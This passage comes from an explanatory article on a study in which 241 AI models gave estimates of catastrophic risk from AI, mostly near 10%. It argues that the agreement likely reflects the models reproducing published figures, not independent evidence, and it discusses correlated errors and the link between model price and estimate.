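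Even a clear trend by release date would have been hard to interpret. Kauk queried all the models on a single day in November 2026, so his sample includes only older models that companies still offered then. These may differ from the models that were most common in 2023.

Agreement on about 10% across 241 model answers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because the models share much of their training text and are aligned by similar methods. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 241 answers carry about as much information as two independent ones.

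It's unclear which figures they might be echoing. Most of them can't have learned the 10% median from the 2024 ESPAI round, because AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. They could have picked up Ord's 10%, Hinton's 10–20% or the 10% median for the loss-of-control wording. They could also have chosen a figure between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16%. Since 10% is an obvious round number for a serious but unlikely danger, a match with any one source is weak evidence that they took the figure from it.

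The estimate for a typical model rose with price, from 7.0% at $0.03 per million tokens (short chunks of text) of input to 13.2% at $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so this could point to something beyond repetition. Kauk says it would fit the possibility that capable models partly understand what they can do, but doesn't show it. They may simply have memorized more of the specialist literature, where high estimates are common. Longer reasoning widened the models' ranges, mostly upwards, but hardly changed their estimates, which looks more like recalling a number than working one out.

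For now, the better explanation is that the models are reproducing published estimates. Kauk suggests a direct test: train models without those estimates and see whether their estimates are still about 10%. Until someone does that, the agreement shouldn't count as additional evidence about the risk. It could still influence the record, because people who ask a chatbot will usually get a number near 10%, and some of them will later answer surveys.
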